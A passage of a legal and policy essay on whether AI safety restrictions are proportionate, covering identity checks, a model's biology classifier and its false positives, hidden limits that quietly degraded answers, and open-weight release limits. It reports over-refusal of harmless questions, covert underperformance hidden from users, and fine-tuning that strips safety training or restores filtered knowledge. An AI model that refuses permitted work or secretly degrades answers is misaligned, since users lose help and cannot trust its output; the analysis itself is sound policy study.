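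For chatbots, compute is the wrong measure, because one short answer could be more dangerous than a million long ones. Checking only customers who want risky uses fits the danger better. Most people would never be checked, but someone who wanted to test software for exploitable flaws would have to apply for access. The drawback is that this requires classifying requests, which will sometimes stop the wrong person.

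A third option is a privacy-preserving credential, which limits what the company learns. A trusted body, such as a bank or professional association, checks a person's documents once and issues a digital certificate. The person can then prove a single fact, such as that they work for an accredited laboratory, without giving the AI company their name. The credential can also be designed so that two companies cannot tell they are serving the same person.

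Such a credential would protect privacy well if the only purpose were to keep unqualified people out. It works less well if the police must be able to find a user who has done harm. The issuer could keep the name sealed until a court ordered its release, much like the German double door, but then users would have to trust the issuer and the court. Credentials can also be lent or stolen. A court applying the necessity stage should therefore ask the government which purpose the rule serves, because a credential may be as effective as the rule for keeping unqualified people out but not for tracing a user who has done harm.

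*Paxton* gives American legislatures little reason to consider such options. The website owners wanted newer methods, such as face scans, that they thought better for privacy. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, so it did not have to decide whether Texas allowed them. EPIC's *Supreme Court Rules that Government Can Impose Age Verification Requirements* (2025), a statement from a privacy group, criticises the ruling for doing too little to encourage checks that protect privacy. A government that ignored a workable credential would find that choice much harder to justify under the EU's "strictly necessary" standard.

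### Who loses access?

At the balancing stage, the effect on people who cannot or will not take an identity check matters more than the number who pass. Some researchers have good reasons to stay anonymous. They might be testing a model for flaws its developer would rather not hear about, or live under a government that punishes contact with foreign companies. If researchers must verify their identity with the company they are studying, that company can turn away its critics. Having an independent body vet researchers would reduce this risk.

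Some rules also burden foreign nationals by treating origin as evidence of risk. Egan and Heim list a director's current affiliation with a research institution from a country of concern as a possible warning sign. That may be a defensible reason to ask further questions, but refusing customers on that basis would exclude many people who have done nothing wrong. The U.S. proposal would go further by letting the Commerce Secretary cut off a whole country if a "significant number" of sellers there offered cloud services that others used for cyberattacks. Gilbert + Tobin observe that many or most of the users there might be legitimate.

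A European court would probably look for a link between the excluded person and the danger other than nationality, given the German ruling on the search for hidden terrorists and the EU rulings on data retention. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models also contained a nationality rule.

A threshold set at the cost of training GPT-4 would hardly affect small firms. But Egan and Heim expected more developers to cross it over time, since the compute used in training was doubling every six to twelve months, and they wanted it reviewed regularly. Small cloud providers are more exposed, because a compliance department costs much the same whether the provider has ten large customers or a thousand. Microsoft has called for know-your-customer rules, and Egan and Heim warned the government to guard against capture by the companies it regulates.

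Vetted access has favoured large organisations more openly. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the first in Project Glasswing, while a two-person security firm protecting a town's water supply had no obvious way to get access. There was a reason to begin with companies whose software runs on billions of devices, and the October programme lets other professionals apply. If a law made such vetting compulsory, it should give applicants published criteria, a decision within a fixed time, reasons for a refusal and an appeal to somebody other than the company. Without reasons, a wrongly refused applicant would not know which fact to dispute.

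## Are model refusals proportionate?

Identity checks control who may use a model, but the model can still refuse requests from people who pass them. Refusals affect many more people than vetted access does, because a classifier can screen every request from every user. Whether a court can review a refusal depends on who decided that the model should refuse.

### Who decided to refuse?

When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to block most requests about biology and chemistry. The proportionality test does not normally apply to a private choice like this.

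Contract law sometimes gives users a partial substitute. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook could delete lawful posts that broke its rules. But the court struck down the company's terms because they did not promise to tell users about a deletion, give reasons and reconsider after hearing from them. A German user could try the same argument against an AI company, but the case would differ because the company would have refused to answer rather than deleted the user's own post.

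The test does apply if a law requires the refusal. The closest precedent is about copyright. An EU directive makes large platforms keep protected films and music off their services, which in practice requires automatic filters. Poland objected that the filters would also block lawful uploads. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive limited freedom of expression and that the EU legislature was responsible for the limit. The court upheld the directive because of its safeguards, but warned that a filter that might not "distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" would violate that freedom.

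A law can also cause refusals without mentioning them. If a company must pay whenever its model helps a criminal, its cheapest response is to refuse anything doubtful. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule that held a bookseller responsible for the content of every book in the shop. Under that rule, a cautious seller would have stocked fewer books, and the public would have lost access to lawful ones. The EU's AI Act could have a somewhat similar effect, since it requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks but lets them choose how. A court could review that duty, but it would be harder to hold the legislature responsible for a single developer's badly tuned classifier.

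Refusals that result from government pressure are the hardest case. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone's speech. A few weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it rejected a claim by social media users because they had not linked the removal of their posts closely enough to pressure from officials. A chatbot user would face the same problem, because outsiders rarely know why a company drew a classifier's boundary where it did. The cyber classifier that Anthropic added in June 2026, around the time of a US government order against two of its models, may be an example of a restriction that resulted from government pressure.

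### Are a model's answers speech?

A user who challenges a legally required refusal must also show that it limits a right. The obvious candidate is freedom of expression, which includes the right to receive information, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model's output.

Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. In 1965, for example, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to send in a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold also argues that a company makes editorial choices when it selects training data and designs a model's guardrails, as a newspaper editor does. This second argument doesn't help a user frustrated by a refusal, because it protects the company's decision to refuse.

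Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) take the opposite view in *Intentionally Unintentional*. They argue that a general-purpose model's output is not speech because the model has no intention to communicate, and that without a speaker, users have at most a weak right to receive it. A federal judge in Florida was similarly sceptical in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. The company asked for the case to be dismissed on free-speech grounds, but the judge refused because it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties later settled, so no appeal court considered the question.

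The argument from intention seems weaker when applied to the reader. An automatic weather station doesn't intend to say anything, but a government that forbade people to read the station's measurements would still be keeping information from them.

International law may avoid the problem that AI output lacks a speaker. In *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, Aswad (2026) argues that Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on this subject, protects people's right to seek and receive information of any kind, including AI output. Any government restriction on that output must therefore have a basis in law and be necessary for a purpose the article lists. A Council of Europe (2026) document on generative AI starts from a similar text, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

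Aswad adds that AI companies should respect freedom of expression in their own operations. This expectation comes from standards of corporate responsibility, which users generally cannot enforce in court but which can still be useful for criticising a company's rules. Calvet-Bademunt, for example, turned the requirements of Article 19 into a checklist and applied it to eight AI providers' policies on disinformation.

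The dispute matters most in the United States, where it may determine which tier of scrutiny courts apply. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that if the First Amendment did apply, a law that stopped models from explaining how to build a bomb could be a prior restraint, an advance ban on speech that American courts rarely allow. In Europe, a government with good evidence could still defend such a law successfully.

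### Does the Digital Services Act cover refusals?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to imposing a proportionality test on a company's own refusals. Article 14(4) requires providers of intermediary services, which include social networks and search engines, to be "diligent, objective and proportionate" when enforcing the restrictions in their terms. They must also have due regard to users' fundamental rights.

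On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" and qualifies because it can search the web to respond. But Article 14(4) applies to intermediary services of every size. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that the Commission and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024.

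Those duties probably do not cover an ordinary chatbot refusal. ChatGPT had 159.1 million search users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages.

Article 14 is also hard to apply to refusals because it concerns restrictions on information that users provide. A prompt is information from the user, so a company that blocks a prompt arguably restricts it. But the user mainly loses the answer, which the company's own model would have produced. Article 14(4) therefore fits a refusal to search the web better than a refusal to explain how a virus spreads. The European Commission's notice of the decision, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, does not mention refusals.

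The designation also requires OpenAI to assess the systemic risks of its service, including risks to fundamental rights, and to reduce them with proportionate measures by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that the assessment must cover. If they are right, the Commission could ask OpenAI whether ChatGPT refuses too much or, because the assessment also covers public security, too little. An individual user would still not get an answer to a blocked question.

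Users would have more rights if the law treated ChatGPT as an online platform, because the DSA makes platforms give reasons for removing users' content and handle complaints. But those rights concern content that users supply, so the problem with the missing answer would remain. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), written at the think tank The Future Society, argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. The designation doesn't apply to Anthropic's Claude, although Claude can also search the web and might therefore have the general duties.

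### What Fable 5 blocked

Fable 5's biology classifier was meant to stop the model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an exercise in which six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The sample was small, and because every team used the model, the exercise cannot show how well the generalists would have done without it. It still adds to the evidence of a possible serious risk.

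When a classifier blocked a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said at launch that its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, many of whom never ask about biology.

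Outside testers found higher refusal rates on scientific work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected results from Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and the team behind the Agents' Last Exam test. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small online study, tested the model on 120 standard multiple-choice questions during launch week.

| Who measured | What they counted | Share blocked or passed to the weaker model |
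|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions by all users | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a mixed set of tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| The launch-week study | 120 academic questions | 36% |

The launch-week study is the most useful for measuring false positives because its questions were harmless. The classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of 15 on virology. With so few questions, that difference could be due to chance. The classifier blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

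In July, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reported that the model also refused medical exam questions and routine cases of inherited metabolic disease. The researchers could not tell whether the biology classifier caused these refusals, because Anthropic's example of its target was predicting how a genetic change affects a virus's shell.

The classifier was the likely cause, judging by Anthropic's later account. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that the company deliberately launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked" rather than delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic had since rewritten the classifier's rules, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. People could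 now ask about lab results, symptoms and coursework, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

### A small error rate and a rare danger

Even an accurate classifier will mostly block harmless requests if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose users send a million biology requests and one in 100,000 comes from somebody planning serious harm, which makes 10 dangerous requests. The classifier catches nine of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

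harmless requests blocked = 1% × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

dangerous share of all blocked requests = 9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%

About 1,100 people with innocent questions are turned away for each dangerous request that the classifier stops.

Fable 5's launch classifier made many more mistakes than that. In the launch-week study, it blocked 32 of the 45 questions (71%) on high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine. If Anthropic's 85% reduction applied equally to such questions, the rate would have fallen to about 11% in August. We assume that the broad launch version caught all 10 dangerous requests and the narrower August version caught nine.

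| Classifier | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless blocks per dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, 71% false positives | 711,000 | 10 | 71,000 |
| Narrower, 11% | 107,000 | 9 | 12,000 |
| Hypothetical, 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 1,100 |

These figures are illustrative, since exam questions are not typical requests and the misuse and detection rates are invented. At the necessity and balancing stages, a court should weigh the benefit of also blocking the tenth dangerous request against the harm of refusing about 600,000 more harmless ones under the broad version.

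That could still be worthwhile. If each wrongful block wastes five minutes, 600,000 of them waste 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. If one dangerous request in 10,000 would otherwise lead to an attack that kills a million people, blocking the tenth request saves 100 lives in expectation, and many people would accept the lost time. If the attack would kill only 100 people, blocking the request saves a hundredth of a life in expectation, and the broad version is very hard to defend.

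The detection rate is the weakest assumption, because the attackers Anthropic worries about most are skilled and well funded, and can disguise what they want. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them, and found that refusals depended more on the wording of a request than on the biology. The systems could block a routine task with alarming keywords, yet they let through a danger hidden in a protein file. This weakens the case for suitability, but it is also the best argument for a broad classifier, because one that blocks nearly everything in the field depends less on detecting disguised requests.

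Other studies suggest that a narrower classifier need not be less safe. Weidener and Brkić (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models identical biology prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. They scored the models with a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

*BioTIER* (2026) compared 52 models on a scale where a model that refuses everything scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, though it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting requests with both harmful and harmless uses. *BioTIER* concluded that a developer can make a model refuse more dangerous requests without making it refuse more harmless biology requests.

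If a law had required the June classifier, the government could have argued that nothing narrower was ready. Courts accepted that kind of argument early in the pandemic, and two months of over-blocking during urgent repairs would be fairly easy to justify. After August, the government would have had to show that the narrower version missed too many dangerous requests. Anthropic wrote that the retrained classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but did not give a detection rate, which a court would need more than the 85% figure.

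Classifiers can also become broader again. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for the successor model, Fable 5.1, because the model was more capable in that area. A law that permanently fixed the boundary, whether broad or narrow, would therefore be a mistake.

### Limits the user cannot see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a restriction that gave users no notice. It still answered requests for help with building frontier language models, but less well, because Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers who might have weaker safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the programmer Willison (2026), quotes the original system card, which said the limits would "not be visible to the user". The methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about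 0.03% of traffic.

After protests from researchers, the company announced on 11 June that it would visibly route such requests to Opus 4.8 instead. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for gaps, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop these refusals altogether.

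If a state imposed hidden limits like these, they would probably fail the condition that a restriction must rest on clear and accessible rules. Anthropic had published the general policy in a 319-page document, which might satisfy the requirement of publication. But users could not tell whether the policy had been applied to them, so they could not rephrase a request, complain or go to another provider. They might also mistake a deliberately poor answer for the model's best work and build on it, which a visible refusal would avoid.

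European judges accept some secret measures, such as wiretaps, because a warning would defeat the purpose. In *Big Brother Watch*, the British interception case, the European Court of Human Rights required independent authorisation for such measures. A government would need a similar safeguard for hidden refusals, and would have to explain why visible ones could not work. Anthropic switched to visible refusals within days, which makes that harder to argue. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring false positives, so a court would have to rely on the company's claim that there were few.

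### Milder ways to refuse

Notice of a refusal is easy to give, but it has to be accurate. In the launch-week study, blocked questions returned an error message stating that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. A student who asked about giraffes would learn only that they had apparently done something wrong. Weidener and Brkić found that 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals in their tests carried the same reason code, which doesn't help users work out what to change.

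Sending blocked questions to a weaker fallback model can greatly reduce the harm from false positives. When Vals AI tested Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions, the score was 55.56% with each block counted as a failure and 93.18% with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions. For questions like these, the fallback removed most of that harm. It helps less with research that only the stronger model can do. It is also safe only while the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, so the company has to test the fallback too. Where it does, a law requiring outright refusal would be hard to justify at the necessity stage.

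Appeals against refusals are hard to provide at scale. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, it will block about 10,000 of every million, and most people will not wait a day for a reviewer to approve a homework question. A company could instead let users flag mistakes, have people review a sample, and publish the error rate. Professionals whom the classifier blocks repeatedly could apply for vetted access.

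Appeals also require records. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and has promised to log staff access and not to train models on the data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to evaluate the model under that rule because it would have had to hand over its secret questions. Keeping only the blocked requests would be enough for appeals, but not for Anthropic's other purpose of detecting attackers who spread a project over many innocent-looking requests.

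## Are limits on releasing model weights proportionate?

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the model and can't refuse requests. The developer may have trained the model to decline dangerous requests, but users can undo this by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further on their own examples. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

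A developer can't recall model weights after publishing them. If somebody discovers a year later that a model can help design a toxin, a company that only sells access can block those requests or withdraw the model, but one that has published the weights can do nothing about the copies other people have downloaded.

The developer's loss of control over released weights also benefits many users. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) credits open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, with enabling new research and broadening access to powerful tools. A hospital can run such a model on patients' records without sending the records to another company. A scientist can study the model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later, whereas the developer of a closed model might have withdrawn it by then. Businesses can switch suppliers without losing what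 they have built.

### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | What the developer may do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Sell access, but never publish the weights | It blocks harmless uses along with dangerous ones |
| Licence before release | Publish once an authority approves | The authority may be slow or arbitrary |
| Staged release | Publish smaller versions first, or publish after a period of restricted access | Others may publish something similar in the meantime |
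| Export control | Share the weights at home, but not with certain foreigners without a licence | A public download reaches every country at once |

Export controls are federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders (Cremean, 2026). They fit published weights badly because a developer who needs a licence to share weights with foreign users must get it before publishing them at all. Just Security objects that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access but do little to prevent domestic misuse.

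The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 avoided this problem. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, it controlled the weights of certain closed models but excluded weights that developers had made public. Oddly, a developer could therefore escape the control by publishing its model's weights. The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models also applied to closed models.

### Does a limit help if others publish?

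To decide whether a limit is suitable, a court needs to know its effect on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what is already possible:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a major attack is 1% a year with existing tools and that publishing a new model would raise it to 1.1%. The model's marginal risk is then 0.1 percentage points. If the attack would kill a million people, stopping the release for a year would save 1,000 lives in expectation. But if a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model after three months, the limit reduces the risk for only a quarter of the year and saves 250. The benefit of the limit therefore depends as much on the model's lead over other open models as on how dangerous the model is.

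Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that anyone claiming a marginal risk should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, provide evidence of the added risk, explain how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. The researchers examined work on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk. That finding concerned much weaker models, but the method is still useful.

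In late 2026, a US ban on ordinary open-weight releases is hard to justify because strong Chinese models are already available to download. Chinese laboratories had become the "global default for open-weight AI", according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). One of their models, Kimi K3, unsettled the American market in July, although it was not quite as good as the best closed models. Stopping an American company from publishing a weaker model would protect almost nobody, since an attacker could use K3 instead. A ban could delay attackers' access to comparable capabilities if it covered only models far ahead of every open one. That delay might be short, since the research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

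Comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a large total increase in risk. If ten developers in turn each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, together they add a full point, though each can say its own contribution was small. A regulator could measure the total increase by also comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available on a certain date. But this wouldn't make a limit on the tenth developer any more effective if the other nine models were already public.

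A limit on publishing model weights would probably pass the suitability stage, as the SIM-card law in *Breyer* did even though it was easy to evade. But the availability of foreign models would count heavily against the limit at the balancing stage.

The limit could also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would push governments, universities and small companies elsewhere towards Chinese models. The danger would increase if those models had weaker safeguards. This is a stronger argument against a general ban than against a limit on a few exceptionally capable models, because most of these users don't need the most capable models.

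### The July 2026 dispute

In July 2026, American officials considered restricting Chinese open models. They suspected that Kimi K3's developers had copied abilities from Anthropic's Fable 5 through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this theft and said the government could impose sanctions. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) doubts that K3's developers could have distilled Fable 5, because the model had been out for only a short time. If distillation works well, withholding weights is a less effective safeguard, because rivals can copy some of a model's abilities through ordinary access.

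According to Lawfare, Nvidia organised an open letter against broad restrictions, and Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed it. The letter argued that open weights increase competition, lower costs and let customers control their own data. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic did not sign, although it said it opposed a ban. Masnick, who is hostile to Anthropic's position, accuses the company of wanting to ban whatever makes open models good.

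Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed, while Anthropic sells access to its own models and had never published any weights.

The policy writer Dean Ball argued that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread. This dispute concerns a different aim from public safety. Protecting an American company's revenue would justify much less interference with publishing than preventing a mass-casualty attack would. A government that restricted Chinese models in retaliation for distillation could not simply cite the evidence about bioweapons to justify the measure in court.

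Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce foreseeable risks. This seems right, though the publisher of an open model has to meet that duty before release because, unlike the developer of a closed model, it can't repair a safeguard afterward.

### Testing, waiting and filtering

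At the necessity stage, a government defending a ban would have to explain why milder measures would not be enough. The most obvious such measure is testing before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it in 2025, by fine-tuning it for biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for high risk. In biology, it did slightly better than existing open models, but not by enough to advance the frontier substantially.

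This test comes close to measuring marginal risk directly, and it is far more informative than asking the unmodified model a dangerous question and recording its refusal. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result covers only the methods its staff tried in 2025. The weights will still be available when somebody invents a better way of fine-tuning them. A regulator could require independent testers and a safety margin for future methods, but it couldn't test those methods in advance.

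Delaying release is another alternative. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive text. It published four versions of increasing size between February and November, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. In August, before OpenAI released the full-size model, two graduate students released their own copy of it. A delay is useful only until others catch up with the developer, and only if someone uses the time.

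Software companies can make good use of the time gained by limiting the release of model weights. Later open models can't exploit flaws that the partners in Project Glasswing have already fixed. The time is less useful against biological threats, because human immune systems can't be updated like software. Governments could use it to stockpile medicines or improve the screening of DNA orders, but those projects may take years.

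Developers can also remove dangerous material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove information relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search engine.

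Filtering has done less well with models trained on genetic sequences. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of this kind, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. In *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on sequences from 110 harmful human viruses. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had never seen. It also gained a slight ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can restore some of what the filter removed, but it does not show that the result would help anyone build a weapon.

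The best alternative to a ban therefore depends on the danger. For a chatbot that might teach novices biology, filtering combined with hostile testing could achieve much of what a ban would, and a court should ask for evidence that these measures aren't enough. The evidence for filtering comes from small models, though, and a much more capable model might work out the missing facts. Filtering works poorly against hacking, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. Delaying release is more promising there. These results are of little use for judging the risk of loss of control, which is harder to test, and nobody could switch off every copy of a published model.

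Controls applied after release might also be less restrictive than a ban on releasing weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The largest open models need more hardware than most people own, so many users rent it. A cloud provider that knows who its largest customers are could stop some misuse without a ban on the weights. This would do little to prevent misuse of a small model that runs on a laptop.

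### Irreversible losses on both sides

A judge might reason, as Robert Warren did in the hydrogen bomb case, that a court can correct a mistaken delay but not a mistaken publication. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*.

But delaying a release has option value only if the regulator learns something while waiting. If it plans no tests and expects no new defences, it will face the same decision next year with the same evidence, and the developer and its users will have lost a year for nothing. A court should therefore ask what the government intends to find out and when it will review the limit.

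Delaying a release can also do irreversible harm to people who would have benefited from the model. In the earlier example, a limit delays a release by three months and saves 250 lives in expectation. If a laboratory would have used the weights to develop a treatment that saves 2,000 lives a year, and the limit delays that treatment by three months too, 500 people die whom the treatment would have saved. Releasing the model later can't reverse those deaths. On these figures, the limit does more harm than good. If the feared attack would kill 10 million people instead of one million, the limit would save 2,500 lives in expectation and be easy to defend.

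The harm a ban would prevent and the benefits it would block are both guesses. Advocates of a ban may count every possible attack but dismiss an unspecified future cure as speculation, while advocates of release may do the reverse. A court should demand the same quality of evidence for each. A named project that cannot proceed without the weights should count for more than a general claim that openness helps science, and a test showing that a model helps novices carry out attacks should count for more than a general fear of AI.

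Some losses from delaying a release are also permanent, though less dramatic. Masnick compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and thinks the models developers build on now may become the basis of later software. If American developers miss the chance to supply those models, a licence two years later may be worth little. Researchers who study the internal workings of models also need access while a model is in use, because their findings are less useful once everybody has moved on to newer ones.

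The government can reduce these losses without allowing the weights to be published, for example by letting vetted laboratories work with the full weights on secure servers. In the earlier scored example, an exception of this kind changed the result from a failing ban to a tie. Secure access wouldn't help a small company that wants independence from its supplier, or a critic who fails the vetting. But it would preserve much of the medical and safety research, whose loss is the hardest to justify.

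### Are weights speech?

A European developer could rely on several rights, so the argument would soon turn to whether the limits are justified. In the United States, a developer who wants demanding review must first persuade a court that publishing weights is speech.

The main precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated such programs as munitions and refused to let him publish either the code or a paper explaining it. Bernstein sued and won in the Ninth Circuit, which held that programmers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but that panel never ruled.

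In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they assess the government's reasons for restricting it. The precedents therefore give developers less protection than the slogan "code is speech" implies.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment does not generally protect distributing weights. People read source code, he reasons, but even a skilled engineer learns nothing from reading billions of numbers, which serve mainly as instructions to a machine. He also borrows an objection to *Junger* from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argues that handing over a padlock is not speech, even if the padlock is the best explanation of how it works. By the same logic, robbing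 a bank would be protected speech because it shows how to rob one.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that a language model's weights are data rather than instructions. They encode a huge collection of human speech that people selected and arranged, and the U.S. Supreme Court protects curated collections even when an algorithm does the sorting. The selection affects the model's output, so a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. People can't read the weights directly, but they can't read the etchings on a CD either, and the music on it is protected expression.

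Comparing model weights to a CD is a good reply to the claim that speech must be readable, but a CD reproduces a song that somebody wrote, while a model produces answers that nobody wrote, including ones that contradict each other. Paradis concedes that models abstract much further from their sources than ordinary compression does, but finds no rule that makes this matter. Paradis also limits the argument to language models. A model trained on protein structures would get only the protection that scientific data gets, so some of the models most useful for designing a pathogen might have the weakest claim to protection.

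Rozenshtein's view seems the better account of raw weights, and *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats sharing them as conduct. But Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on weights might violate users' rights if it prevented them from using a model at all. Most people use models through a company's servers and could not easily make that argument, but someone whose only access to a model is a downloaded copy could.

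Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. They rely on *Bernstein*, saying the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, the machine-readable version of a program. Rozenshtein reads the case more cautiously, saying the court expressly made no ruling on object code. The precedent therefore leaves the question of weights open.

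### The bird flu paper

The closest European precedent for a publishing licence concerns research on the H5N1 bird flu virus. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus MC, a medical centre in Rotterdam, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Fouchier wanted to publish the work in the American journal *Science*, partly so that others could watch for the same mutations in nature.

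The Dutch government decided that sending the paper abroad would count as exporting sensitive technology and required a licence under EU export rules. Fouchier applied under protest in April 2012 and received the licence within days. The paper appeared in June.

Erasmus MC went to court because it didn't accept that scientists need permission to publish. EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain from the licence requirement. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem held that neither exemption applied. It read the exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to stop the spread of weapons, and it found that the research had a practical goal. In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence. Erasmus MC already had one, so it no longer had a sufficient interest in the answer.

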